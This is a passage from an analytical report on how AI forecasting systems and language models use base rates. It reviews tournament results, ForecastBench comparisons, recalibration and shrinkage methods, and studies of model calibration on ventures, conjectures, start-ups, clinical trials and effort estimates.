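Live results suggest that this matters. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), the second part of the analysis, published in May, reports that the optimised GPT-4.1 prompt did worse than the standard one on about 350 tournament questions in autumn 2025. It beat the other bots by an average of 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the standard prompt. Possible reasons include outdated community forecasts and an unrepresentative set of training questions, but nobody has tested them. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did poorly in this part too. The sample is small, but this result agrees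 with Schoenegger and colleagues' even though Metaculus used different questions and models and had news available.

The next tournament's results suggested the opposite. In spring 2026, the GPT-4.1 bot with the optimised prompt came seventh of the 65 bots that Metaculus (2026) ran itself, averaging 6.8 points (95% interval 3.1 to 10.6). No GPT-4.1 bot with the standard prompt reached the top twelve, which required a score of at least 5.9. If one took part, it may have scored only slightly lower than the bot with the optimised prompt.

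### Why the instruction may do so little

Models might already consider base rates without a reminder. This is plausible for models that reason before they answer, and would explain why DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing from new prompts. This explanation fits less well with the older models in Schoenegger and colleagues' first study, because mentioning similar cases in the prompt lowered those models' average forecast.

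A prompt can also change a model's written reasoning much more than its forecast. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* ran an evidence-removal test on 354 questions and found that changes in a small model's written reasoning correlated only weakly (0.215) with changes in its probability. A model could therefore add a paragraph about past cases and still give nearly the same probability.

Alternatively, the model may retrieve a base rate that is wrong or outdated. One of the 100 questions asked whether the 90-day average of a US overnight interest rate would rise between 8 and 15 December 2024. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, when this average had been rising for more than a year. A model using that data to estimate how often the average rises might reasonably answer "almost always". But the US central bank had started to cut rates in September 2024, so by December the average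 was falling.

The models could also have used a rate for the wrong length of time, because none of the 38 prompts in the first study gave the current date. If a type of event has happened three times in ten years, the chance of another "before the end of 2024" is about 26% at the start of that year but only 2% with 23 days left. A model that didn't know the date could recall the right history and still be far off. Schoenegger and colleagues don't report the base rates that the models wrote down, so we can't tell how often either error occurred.

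The best-supported explanation is that information matters more than method. ForecastBench tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the same zero-shot prompt with and without the current market or community forecast for the questions that had one. On those questions, adding the forecast improved the model's Brier score from 0.171 to 0.119. This 0.052 gain is about three times the gain from Base Rate First, although the model may simply have copied the forecast.

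Ye and colleagues varied the information available to models while keeping the method the same, including the instruction to set the outside view first. When models could search the news, their average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. Without research tools, the average stayed about the same. Ye and colleagues also changed the method by adding a notebook that carried over between dates. With the notebook, research used fewer resources, but only six of the twelve models scored better.

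A correct base rate is itself information, though. The prompts in these studies asked models to remember or estimate one rather than look up past cases or use a rate that someone else had looked up. One developer quoted in *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* (2026) reports that strong base rates, combined with market and community forecasts, helped more than clever prompting. Yet Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* (2026), a survey of bot developers, found no link between explicit base rates and tournament scores.

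Even knowing base rates well might not have helped much with the questions Schoenegger and colleagues used. Many, such as the one about the temperature in Clermont-Ferrand, were close to coin flips without current data. Others had an obvious answer, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of 2024. Reference classes should help most when the outcome is neither obvious nor close to even and there is a good record of similar cases.

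### Testing current models

Recent studies often include an instruction about base rates without isolating its effect. *The Corroboration Illusion* compares two versions of a forecasting system, one with a prompt that stresses base rates and caution about speculative news. But that version also reads at most five articles instead of ten and applies a stricter test of relevance, so any difference could come from the articles. Lu's direct and film-script prompts also differ in much more than the mention of base rates.

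Older work has the same problem. Pratt and colleagues' prompts for PaLM 2 share a passage describing a superforecaster who uses "comparison classes of similar events" and base rates. Comparing two prompts that both contain it can't show its effect.

Live tournaments could settle the question, but slowly, because small gains take many questions to detect. FutureSearch (2026), a company whose bot was leading Metaculus's summer tournament at the time, calls a live ranking "the slowest feedback loop in AI". With Base Rate First, the difference from the control had a standard deviation of 0.106 across forecasts. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain g at the usual 5% threshold, a researcher testing one model needs about (2.8 × 0.106 ÷ g)² questions. That is about 340 questions for a gain of 0.016 and about 3,500 for a gain of 0.005. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored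 questions, and not all of them were yes-or-no.

Detecting a small effect takes thousands of questions, which could be generated automatically. Researchers can also calculate the correct base rate for such questions from past data. For the Clermont-Ferrand question, decades of weather records show how often 15 December was warmer than 8 December. These questions would suit the experiment proposed earlier, which compares prompts that state the base rate, ask for it or leave it out. Researchers could also check whether the model had recalled the correct rate.

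## What do the strongest AI forecasting systems do with base rates?

Some of the strongest systems work out base rates explicitly, but it is unclear whether this makes them more accurate. Bot makers who reported doing this scored better in one survey but not in the next. In one well-documented system, giving the model a base rate made almost no difference, because its searches already found better information. However, a program that uses only base rates and market prices, with no language model, does about as well as several leading AI systems.

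### How good the systems are

Metaculus compares bots with people in a tournament series called FutureEval, where a team of the ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for what happened to the professionals' probability. A negative score means the professionals did better.

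The table shows scores for six tournaments from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column illustrates each score with an example in which the professionals gave the actual outcome a 60% chance.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 49% |
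| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). But professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings and six of the top ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose bot came third in the spring. AI systems finished the summer contest in first and second place, and no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

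The third comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced probable parity in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. According to *The Copier Line*, the institute's own test of Cassi, one of the leading systems, gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data can't show whether Cassi or the superforecasters are better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim, citing a small sample of the company's client work.

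A high score on ForecastBench may be weak evidence of how a system uses base rates, because many of the questions come with a market price. According to *The Copier Line*, 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. A system can therefore do well on these questions by copying the price.

### What bot makers report

Until recently, elaborate scaffolds added little. Metaculus runs simple bots that search once, use the standard prompt with its advice to favour the status quo, and combine five forecasts. The best simple bot came 2nd of 96 bots in Q2 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with their own scaffolds beat the simple version by 5 to 11 points per question. Explicit base rates are one of several things those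 scaffolds might have added.

Metaculus surveyed developers after the autumn tournament, and 29 of the 39 who answered were prize winners (grace_mclain, 2026, *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey*). Among the winners, calculating base rates "in a rigorous way" correlated with the score (r = 0.38, p = 0.032). Metaculus reports that 40% of the top 15 winners did this, compared with 7% of the bottom half. None of the non-winners and 34% of the winners looked up similar questions that had already resolved, but this didn't separate the best winners from the rest.

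These percentages describe only 29 winners. Six of the top 15 developers (40%) calculated base rates, as did one of the other 14 (7%). If calculating base rates had no effect on rank, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. Metaculus also tested many other practices, so a few were likely to look useful by chance.

Developers who calculate base rates may also work harder or spend more. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question, against $0.50 in the bottom half, and winners made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for non-winners. Developers who pay for a separate base-rate step probably also pay for more searches and more runs. The correlation doesn't control for effort or spending, and it relies on each developer's own idea of what "rigorous" means.

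As a partial check, Metaculus compared answers to the spring 2026 survey with the average scores of 42 bots that had forecast at least 100 questions.

| Practice | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating base rates explicitly | r = 0.38 among winners (p = 0.032) | r = 0.02 (p = 0.907) |
| Checking similar questions | 34% of winners, no non-winners (p = 0.04) | r = 0.34 (p = 0.031) |
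| Capping extreme forecasts | r = 0.48 among winners (p = 0.005) | r = −0.03 (p = 0.853) |

The two results for base rates are imprecise enough that they could both reflect the same true correlation. Because the samples are small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.65 for the autumn figure and from −0.29 to 0.33 for the spring one, so a true correlation of 0.2 would fit both. The groups also differ, since the autumn figure covers only winners.

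The evidence for checking similar questions held up better, but this was one of 33 features in the spring survey, and Metaculus found none of them significant after correcting for the number of features. Checking might help because earlier questions of the same kind show how often such events happen and how strictly question writers define them. But the spring survey also counted checking similar prediction markets, and a bot that finds a live market on nearly the same event gets a current price, which is much more informative than a base rate.

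Both surveys could also miss a real benefit, since bots without an explicit step may still use base rates unprompted.

### Separate reports for the two views

The bot that won the Q2 2025 tournament keeps the outside and inside views apart. Its maker, who goes by Panshul42, has published the code and described the process to Metaculus:

1. The bot researches how often similar events have happened and writes an outside-view report.
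2. It researches the current situation and writes an inside-view report.
3. It makes five final predictions, two with Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later Sonnet 4), two with o4-mini and one with o3.

Panshul42 first got the reports from commercial research services, then switched to an agent that takes six or seven steps to search Google and read the pages it finds.

One question in that tournament was whether there would be a successful coup in Africa or Latin America before July. A news search would return reports of unrest in particular countries, but probably no count of past coups. A separate outside-view report makes the bot look for that count. If it found, say, eight successful coups in the previous five years, the formula for repeated events given earlier would put the chance of at least one in the next ten weeks at about 26%. The bot could then adjust that estimate up or down based on the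 inside-view report.

This design addresses two of the difficulties described earlier: noticing that a question calls for a base rate and finding one. The models that make the final predictions still have to decide how much weight to give the base rate, and they could give too much to a vivid inside-view report.

The win is weak evidence for the design, because the bot also had better search and a mix of models. Metaculus' simple o3 bot, which had no outside-view report, came second. The professionals beat the bot team, which included Panshul42's bot, by 20 points per question, and every professional outscored every bot on the shared questions.

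Later winners have not clearly followed the same plan. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, runs several news and research services in parallel and takes screenshots of the web pages that will be used to settle a question. Metaculus's summary of its maker's description lists no separate outside-view report. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers* quotes several developers who found that extra roles and clever structure hurt performance, though many of them couldn't run controlled tests.

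### Starting from a base rate

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives a more detailed account of a system that starts from an explicit number. The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, or BLF, first appeared in April 2026 and runs mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It works as follows:

1. The prompt includes a starting estimate. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, this is the current market price or community forecast. For automatically generated questions about data, it is the base rate for that type of question.
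2. The model chooses an action, such as searching the web, reading a page or fetching a data series. Each time, it also updates a written summary with a probability, a confidence level, the evidence on each side and the open questions.
3. After at most ten steps, it submits a probability, which the system limits to between 2% and 98%.
4. The system repeats the process five times and combines the answers.
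5. It recalibrates the result, using how earlier forecasts turned out.

The base rates are close to 0% for new vaccines and for tenfold jumps in armed conflict, 23% for any increase in conflict, 58% for share prices and 99% for questions about swimming world records.

Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025, with search tools that filtered out later pages. A second model checked the search results BLF received and still flagged 1.5% of them for containing later information. The table compares BLF's Brier scores with those of Cassi and of a program that only repeats the market price or base rate.

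| Forecaster | Market questions | Data questions |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Market price or base rate only | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Cassi | 0.032 | 0.163 |
| BLF | 0.026 | 0.139 |

Only one of four AI systems, BLF, beat the simple program by a statistically significant margin overall, but its lead on market questions alone was not significant. On the data questions, base rates alone achieved about two thirds of BLF's improvement over always forecasting 50%.

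Even so, Murphy found that including the base rate in BLF's prompt had a "negligible effect", because the model found better data by searching. This makes sense if searching gives the model a narrower reference class. A model that can look up a particular chess player's ratings has little use for the share of all players whose ratings rise by at least 1%. BLF may therefore still be using base rates, but replacing a general one with a more specific one.

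Murphy replaced the language model with a nearest-neighbour program for questions about seasonal data such as temperatures, which the model had trouble forecasting. Such programs find the past cases most similar to the present one and base the forecast on what happened next, which is a pure form of reference class forecasting. Some of BLF's lead over the base rates therefore comes from a better reference class rather than from the model's reasoning.

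### What the written summary adds

Murphy also ran BLF without the running summary. The table shows how much the summary changed the Brier index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 50.

| Model | Market questions | Data questions | Overall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.3 | +0.7 | +3.0 (2.0 to 4.3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +4.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 (1.1 to 3.0) |
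| GPT-5.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 (−0.9 to 0.0) |

The summary clearly helped the two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4, and Murphy couldn't establish why. Almost all of the gain came on market questions, where the starting estimate is a price, so better use of the base rates in the prompt can't explain it. The summary may have helped by making forecasts vary less between runs. On market questions, the typical spread between runs fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

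Despite its name, BLF doesn't apply the odds rule, because the model simply writes down a new probability after each step. Murphy tested a version that does the arithmetic, using 80 of the questions. It started from the market price, or from 50% if there was none. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical if it were not. The new odds were

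new odds = old odds × [(rating if Yes + 0.5) ÷ (rating if No + 0.5)]^α

Ratings of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 1.9. With α = 1 the odds are multiplied by 1.9, while with α = 0.35 they are multiplied by only 1.25. An α below 1 allows for search results that repeat each other and so count the same evidence twice. Such double counting may have hurt the results of the Bayesian prompts in earlier experiments.

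The best version of the formula used α = 0.35 and reached a Brier index of 65.7, compared with 63.1 for the starting estimates alone and 70.4 for BLF's informal updating. When the model rated raw search results without the running summary, the best α was 0.05 or zero, so the forecasts were most accurate when the formula gave the evidence little or no weight. The formula did clearly worse than informal updating even though Murphy chose each α on the same 80 questions used to measure its accuracy, which should have favoured the formula. The problem is probably the model's ratings, since the rule itself is correct.

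### A base rate lost and another found

In an example from Murphy's paper, a model gives a base rate and then abandons it. In January 2025, President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the new name before July, which it did not.

In one of BLF's five runs, the forecast started at 50% and dropped to 5% after the first search, when the model put the base rate below 1% because attempts to rename places usually fail. The model then read about the executive order and Google Maps' label change, and the forecast jumped to 65%, multiplying the odds by about 35. It stayed there for seven steps of inconclusive searching, then fell to 28% at the end because WorldAtlas uses static map images and "static sites take 1–3 years to update".

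The model was right to drop the first reference class, since most attempts to rename a place don't have a government order behind them. The second fits the question much better because it concerns how quickly such websites change. But the deadline was only about five months after the order. If updates take at least a year, 28% was still far too high. The model gave no source for the one-year figure, so some caution about it was reasonable.

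The other four runs missed the static maps, and the average of all five was 57%. That average scored 0.32, compared with 0.08 for the run that found the second base rate.

### Outside views that no single run expresses

A system can also apply an outside view by averaging, shrinking or recalibrating its models' forecasts after the models have written their rationales, so the rationales would not include these adjustments.

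Averaging mainly removes noise. Suppose the right probability is 20% and each run misses it by about 15 percentage points in a random direction. This error adds 0.0225 to the expected Brier score of a single run, but only 0.0045 to the expected score of a five-run average. If one run relies mostly on history and another on the news, the average also gives weight to both. But averaging can't correct an error that most runs share, as in the WorldAtlas question. Adding more forecasters doesn't always help either. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the top ten, according to Wilson.

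Shrinkage pulls the average toward a chosen centre. With L(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, the version that Murphy describes is

L(final forecast) = α × (average L of the runs) + (1 − α) × L(base rate)

This is the correction that Kahneman and Tversky proposed for book sales, applied to log odds, with α in place of the correlation ρ. If the runs agree on 40%, the base rate is 5% and α is 0.7, the final forecast is 24%. The formula for α is

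α = Kτ² ÷ (Kτ² + σ²)

where K is the number of runs, σ² is the variance between them and τ² measures how far the right answers usually lie from the base rate. When the runs disagree, α falls and the base rate counts for more.

This method has a weakness, because runs can agree and still be wrong. Five runs that read the same misleading headline will produce similar forecasts, so α will be close to one when the base rate is most needed. Kahneman and Tversky's ρ avoids this problem because it depends on how well past predictions matched results. Murphy tried a simpler rule based on the same idea, fitted the amount of shrinkage to the data, and found that no shrinkage worked best.

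Recalibration does learn from results. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to past forecasts and their outcomes:

L(new forecast) = a × L(old forecast) + b

Recalibration uses the system's own record as the reference class, so it corrects each forecast according to how often events happened when the system gave them a similar probability. The fitting method also guarantees that the average recalibrated forecast on the past questions equals the share that resolved Yes. If the system's probabilities were too high on average, recalibration therefore lowers their average to the base rate of the question set, even if none of the system's runs considered a base rate.

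### When a pull toward the middle goes the wrong way

If a is below one, recalibration pulls every forecast toward a fixed point, and b determines where that point is. When b = 0, that point is 50%. The table shows the effect of a = 0.7 with the fixed point at 50% and at 20%, which is the share of yes-or-no questions in Metaculus' Q2 2025 tournament that resolved Yes.

| Original forecast | Pulled toward 50% | Pulled toward 20% |
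|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 27% | 20% |
| 40% | 43% | 33% |
| 60% | 57% | 47% |
| 90% | 82% | 75% |

Although it looks cautious, pulling a forecast toward 50% moves it away from the base rate when the forecast lies between the two. An overconfident forecast of 90% falls whether it is pulled toward 50% or toward the base rate. A system that shrinks toward 50% because it has no base rate, or that counts a failed run as 50%, will move forecasts the wrong way on many tournament questions. If four runs give 95% and a fifth fails and is counted as 50%, the plain average drops to 86%, although nothing about the event has changed. Averaging the log odds instead gives 91%.

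The error matters most for rare events. If events of some kind happen 5% of the time and a system raises a correct 5% forecast to 11%, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.004. But on the logarithmic scale that Metaculus uses, it loses about 2.4 points per question on average, nine times the gap between the professionals and the bots in summer 2026.

Even if the overall average is right, pulling a forecast toward it can be wrong for a particular question, because the whole question set is a very broad reference class. Murphy therefore tried a hierarchical version of Platt scaling, which adds a separate correction for each source of questions. This narrows the class, but perhaps not enough. Wikipedia questions, for example, share one correction, which cannot suit both the questions about vaccines, with a base rate near 0%, and the ones about swimming records, with a base rate of 99%.

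The share of questions that resolve Yes can also change. It rose from 20% in Q2 2025 to 33% in spring 2026, which almost doubled the odds of Yes. If nothing in the questions had revealed the change, a system recalibrated on the Q2 2025 set would have given 30% to events in the spring 2026 set that should have received about 46%.

Recalibration has helped some systems. Metaculus found that it improved the Brier scores of bots from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, the same improvement as the Base Rate First prompt showed in the more favourable analysis. Metaculus also cites a system by Phan and colleagues whose score improved from 0.0999 to 0.0934 with recalibration, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. But nobody had recalibrated the crowd's forecasts, which might have improved too.

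Stronger systems seem to gain less. Murphy found no clear benefit for BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, the hierarchical version raised the Brier index by 1.8 points without the market price in the prompt and by 1.0 with it. Murphy attributes the smaller gain to the price already being an informative starting point, which leaves less to correct.

Some developers instead extremise forecasts, pushing them away from 50%. This can make sense when several forecasters have different evidence, because their average is too cautious. But extremising also ignores the base rate. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a forecast of 20% becomes 11%, even if 20% was the base rate and there was no other evidence. In the spring 2026 survey, bots that extremised tended to score worse (r = −0.30, p = 0.055), though this too could be chance.

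Caps on extreme forecasts rely on a different base rate, which is how often the system itself goes badly wrong. A bot may misread a question or rely on old news and then answer with near certainty. Suppose a cap raises a forecast of 0.1% to 2%. On the logarithmic scale, this lowers the score by about 2 points if the event doesn't happen and raises it by about 300 if it does. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 of these forecasts turns out wrong. A developer can check that against the bot's record without knowing anything about the events themselves.

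## Do models judge project outcomes by what similar projects achieved?

Models can judge a project by what similar projects achieved when the prompt contains that record, but there is little evidence that they look for it unprompted. In one tournament, several language models ranked new business ventures better than managers and investors did, but a good ranking doesn't require a base rate. In studies that ask for probabilities, average forecasts range from slightly too low to six times too high. The leading models mostly overestimate how long their own work will take, whereas people usually underestimate it.

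### Thirty live ventures

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a forecasting tournament on 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps pay for new products before they go on sale. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into a summary of about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the platform and the money raised so far.

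Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. In each comparison, it wrote an analysis of the two projects and then picked the one it expected to raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. A group of 346 managers made the same comparisons, about three each. Three investors, all current or recent MBA students with experience in fields such as venture capital, ranked the 30 projects on paper and on camera, so that they couldn't use AI.

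The table compares the rankings with the money the projects raised. A rank correlation of 1 means a ranking exactly matches the order of the amounts raised, and 0 means no relationship.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

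The best investor got 60% of pairs right according to the paper's introduction, but 67% according to its results section. The 67% figure fits a correlation of 0.45 better. The figures come from a draft dated 3 February 2026. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes a tournament of the same size.

Gemini's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor could be chance (p = 0.063). The contest also included about twenty models and only three investors, so a model was more likely to come first by luck. Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, which makes luck less likely, but closely related models produce similar rankings, so their scores aren't independent confirmation. In a second test on 26 other projects, without human forecasters, the correlations were slightly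 lower and mostly the same models did well.

Csaszar and colleagues also compared the money raised by each forecaster's top five picks with the total raised by the five most successful projects. Twelve forecasters' picks raised more than 83% of that amount, while the best investor's picks raised 50%. The managers reached 85% despite their poor overall ranking.

This measure depends heavily on one project, which raised $481,926, or about 41% of the top five's total. By the paper's figures, a forecaster who left it out could have scored at most 72%. All the forecasters who scored above 83% must therefore have picked it, and the measure is weak evidence of how well they judged the other 29 projects.

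### What a ranking leaves out

A forecaster can rank projects perfectly and still be badly wrong about how many will succeed. Suppose a forecaster gives two projects a 98% chance of success each and eight others an 88% chance each, and only the first two succeed. Both successes rank above all the failures, but the forecasts add up to nine expected successes. The table compares these forecasts with two alternatives.

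| Forecasts | The two that succeed | The eight that fail | Expected successes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% | 9 | 0.62 |
| Original, with all odds divided by 50 | 49% | 13% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Base rate for every project | 20% | 20% | 2 | 0.16 |

Dividing the odds corrects the level of the forecasts but leaves their order unchanged, so the original and corrected forecasts get the same score on a ranking test. The original forecaster would also score far higher on that test than someone who gave every project the base rate, despite having a much worse Brier score.

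Two projects from the same reference class share a base rate, and under the odds rule that base rate cancels out when a model compares them. So the models in the Kickstarter tournament could have produced the same rankings without knowing how much such projects usually raise.

Narrower reference classes could still have helped the models. If kitchen gadgets usually raise more than phone apps, for example, a model could use that difference to rank a gadget above an app. The tournament scored only the models' choices, so we can't tell from it whether they used reference classes this way. A simple extension would be to ask the models for the probability that each project reaches its funding goal, then compare the average with the share that do.

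Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a large gap between how well a model ranked problems by its chance of solving them and how well it estimated its overall success rate. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and gave itself a probability of at least 50% of resolving each one. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved 9.

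| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved | Forecast with odds divided by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 53% | 2 (5%) | 6% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62% | 1 (5%) | 9% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72% | 3 (18%) | 14% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 83% | 3 (38%) | 23% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90% | 0 | 36% |

The ranking was useful, since a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. Dividing all the odds by 16, as in the last column, would have lowered the expected number of solutions to nine and the Brier score to about 0.087. Always forecasting 10.3%, the share actually solved, would have scored 0.093. Almost all of the possible improvement therefore came from correcting the overall level of the forecasts, although nobody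 could have known the factor of 16 or the 10.3% in advance.

The model might have been less overconfident about open conjectures in general, because listing only those it rated above 50% also selected the ones it had overrated. Kahneman and Tversky intended their correction toward the class average for such cases. The ranking result is also less certain than it looks, since five of the nine solutions came from two arguments.

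### Average forecasts and actual rates

Comparing the average forecast with the actual rate is a simple way to check the level, and the results vary widely.

| What the models forecast | Average forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up funding, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.78% |
| Start-up funding, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.5% | 0.78% |
| Completion of cancer trials, several models | 66–71% | 75% |
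| Solving open conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The start-up figures come from *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026), which covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. In 528 cases, or 0.78%, the company raised a Series A round, usually its first large venture capital investment, within 18 months. Three Gemini models forecast whether the company would do so for a sample of 6,753 launches. They saw eleven facts about each launch, including its category, votes and comments, but not the product's name or description.

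The prompt also gave the 0.78% base rate, and all three models stayed near it. Their average forecasts imply about 88 funded launches for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34 for each of the others, when 53 were actually funded. The models gave a funded launch a higher forecast than an unfunded one 70 to 73% of the time. They ranked outcomes about as well as the model in the conjecture study, which had no base rate to start from. The two tasks differ too much to prove that the base rate kept the Gemini forecasts at a sensible level, but the experiment would be easy to repeat without the base rate.

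A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, ranked the launches better, at 83%. It was fitted to 47,071 other launches, using 61 facts about each. In effect, it could draw on many narrow reference classes, while the Gemini models had one broad rate. The Gemini models also had almost no room to reason before answering, so the comparison may understate what they can do.

A base rate that is accurate overall can be wrong for a particular year. Among launches in 2020, 1.29% led to a Series A round, compared with 0.50% in 2022, after the investment boom had ended. The prompt gave the year and quarter of each launch, but the 0.78% base rate was an average over the whole period. A forecaster in 2022 who relied on rates from the two previous years would have expected more than twice as many successes as there were.

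In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), models forecast whether phase 3 cancer trials would be completed, not whether the treatments would work. Phase 3 trials are the large studies that usually come last before a treatment's approval. Claude and GPT-5.5 were too pessimistic, giving average forecasts of 66% and 71% when 75% of the trials were completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still had Brier scores of 0.101 to 0.130, much better than the 0.193 from using the base rate alone. Some of this accuracy may come from remembering the outcomes, which is the problem the paper examines.

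DeepSeek scored 0.223, worse than the base rate, because it answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Recalibration improved its score to 0.148, so its answers evidently contained useful information, but they didn't allow for trials that don't turn out as their details suggest.

Whether models overestimate the chance that a treatment works is a separate question. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) predicts that they do, because journals publish more successes than failures and models learn from what journals publish. It proposes giving models the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed trials and looking at the probabilities of success they assign to the trials that failed. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would give some failed trials a high probability of success, so a better test is to compare the average forecast over all trials with the share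 that succeeded. The same design would also work for attempts to replicate published experiments.

Models forecast well when they have detailed results from similar cases. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gave five models data on how often various AI agents succeeded at cybersecurity tasks, then had them estimate the success rate of an agent whose results it had withheld. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically within 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points of the actual rate, and all five models did much better than simple rules of thumb. This is close to pure reference class forecasting, although a success rate over many tasks is easier to predict than a single outcome.

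Without such a record, models again overestimate how often they will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short programming tasks, asking for the chance of success before each attempt. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, though newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) finds that on other prediction tasks, a model's probabilities within one subject are often all too high or all too low, but still help rank cases by likelihood. Recalibration could correct much of this error, but it requires past outcomes from the same kind of task.

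### When the prompt mentions past overruns

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested twenty models for thirty biases, including the planning fallacy. In each planning test, a model acting as a manager decides what percentage of the available time to allocate to a project. In a separate conversation, it receives the same task plus the percentage by which similar projects overran. A model that barely changes its allocation counts as biased. The researchers ran 1,000 planning tests per model, covering 200 management situations.

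GPT-4o appears to have scored about −0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, where positive scores indicate the human error and 0 indicates no bias. This suggests that it did not ignore the overruns. But the score is an average, so the model may have added too little time in some tests and too much in others.

The design has two other weaknesses. A model that had already allowed for typical delays in its first answer would be right not to change it, but would look biased. The answers also had to be multiples of 10% and could not exceed 100%. If a model first allocates 70% and then reads that similar projects overran by half, it can't choose the matching figure of 105%.

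As with the lawyer-engineer problem, the prompt supplies the base rate, so the test can't show whether a model would consider past overruns unprompted. The models tested are also old, and GPT-4o was among the most capable.

### 150 hours or 4,000

In 2010, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik gave software professionals a description of a meal-booking website with eight features. One group estimated the hours needed for the whole job, and their median estimate was 220. Another group first said how much they could finish in a week of 30 working hours and then estimated the rest, and their median estimate was 85.

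Çalıklı and Alhamed (2025), in *Impact of Request Formats on Effort Estimation*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. They also wrote 88 new job descriptions, each with eight features from real open-source projects. The table shows median estimates in working hours.

| Who estimates | Job | Direct question | One week first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software professionals | Meal booking | 220 | 85 |
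| GPT-4 | Meal booking | 2,000 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meal booking | 1,200 | 150 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Meal booking | 160 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | New jobs | 4,000 | 150 |
| Llama 3.1 | New jobs | 2,850 | 150 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | New jobs | 1,000 | 135 |

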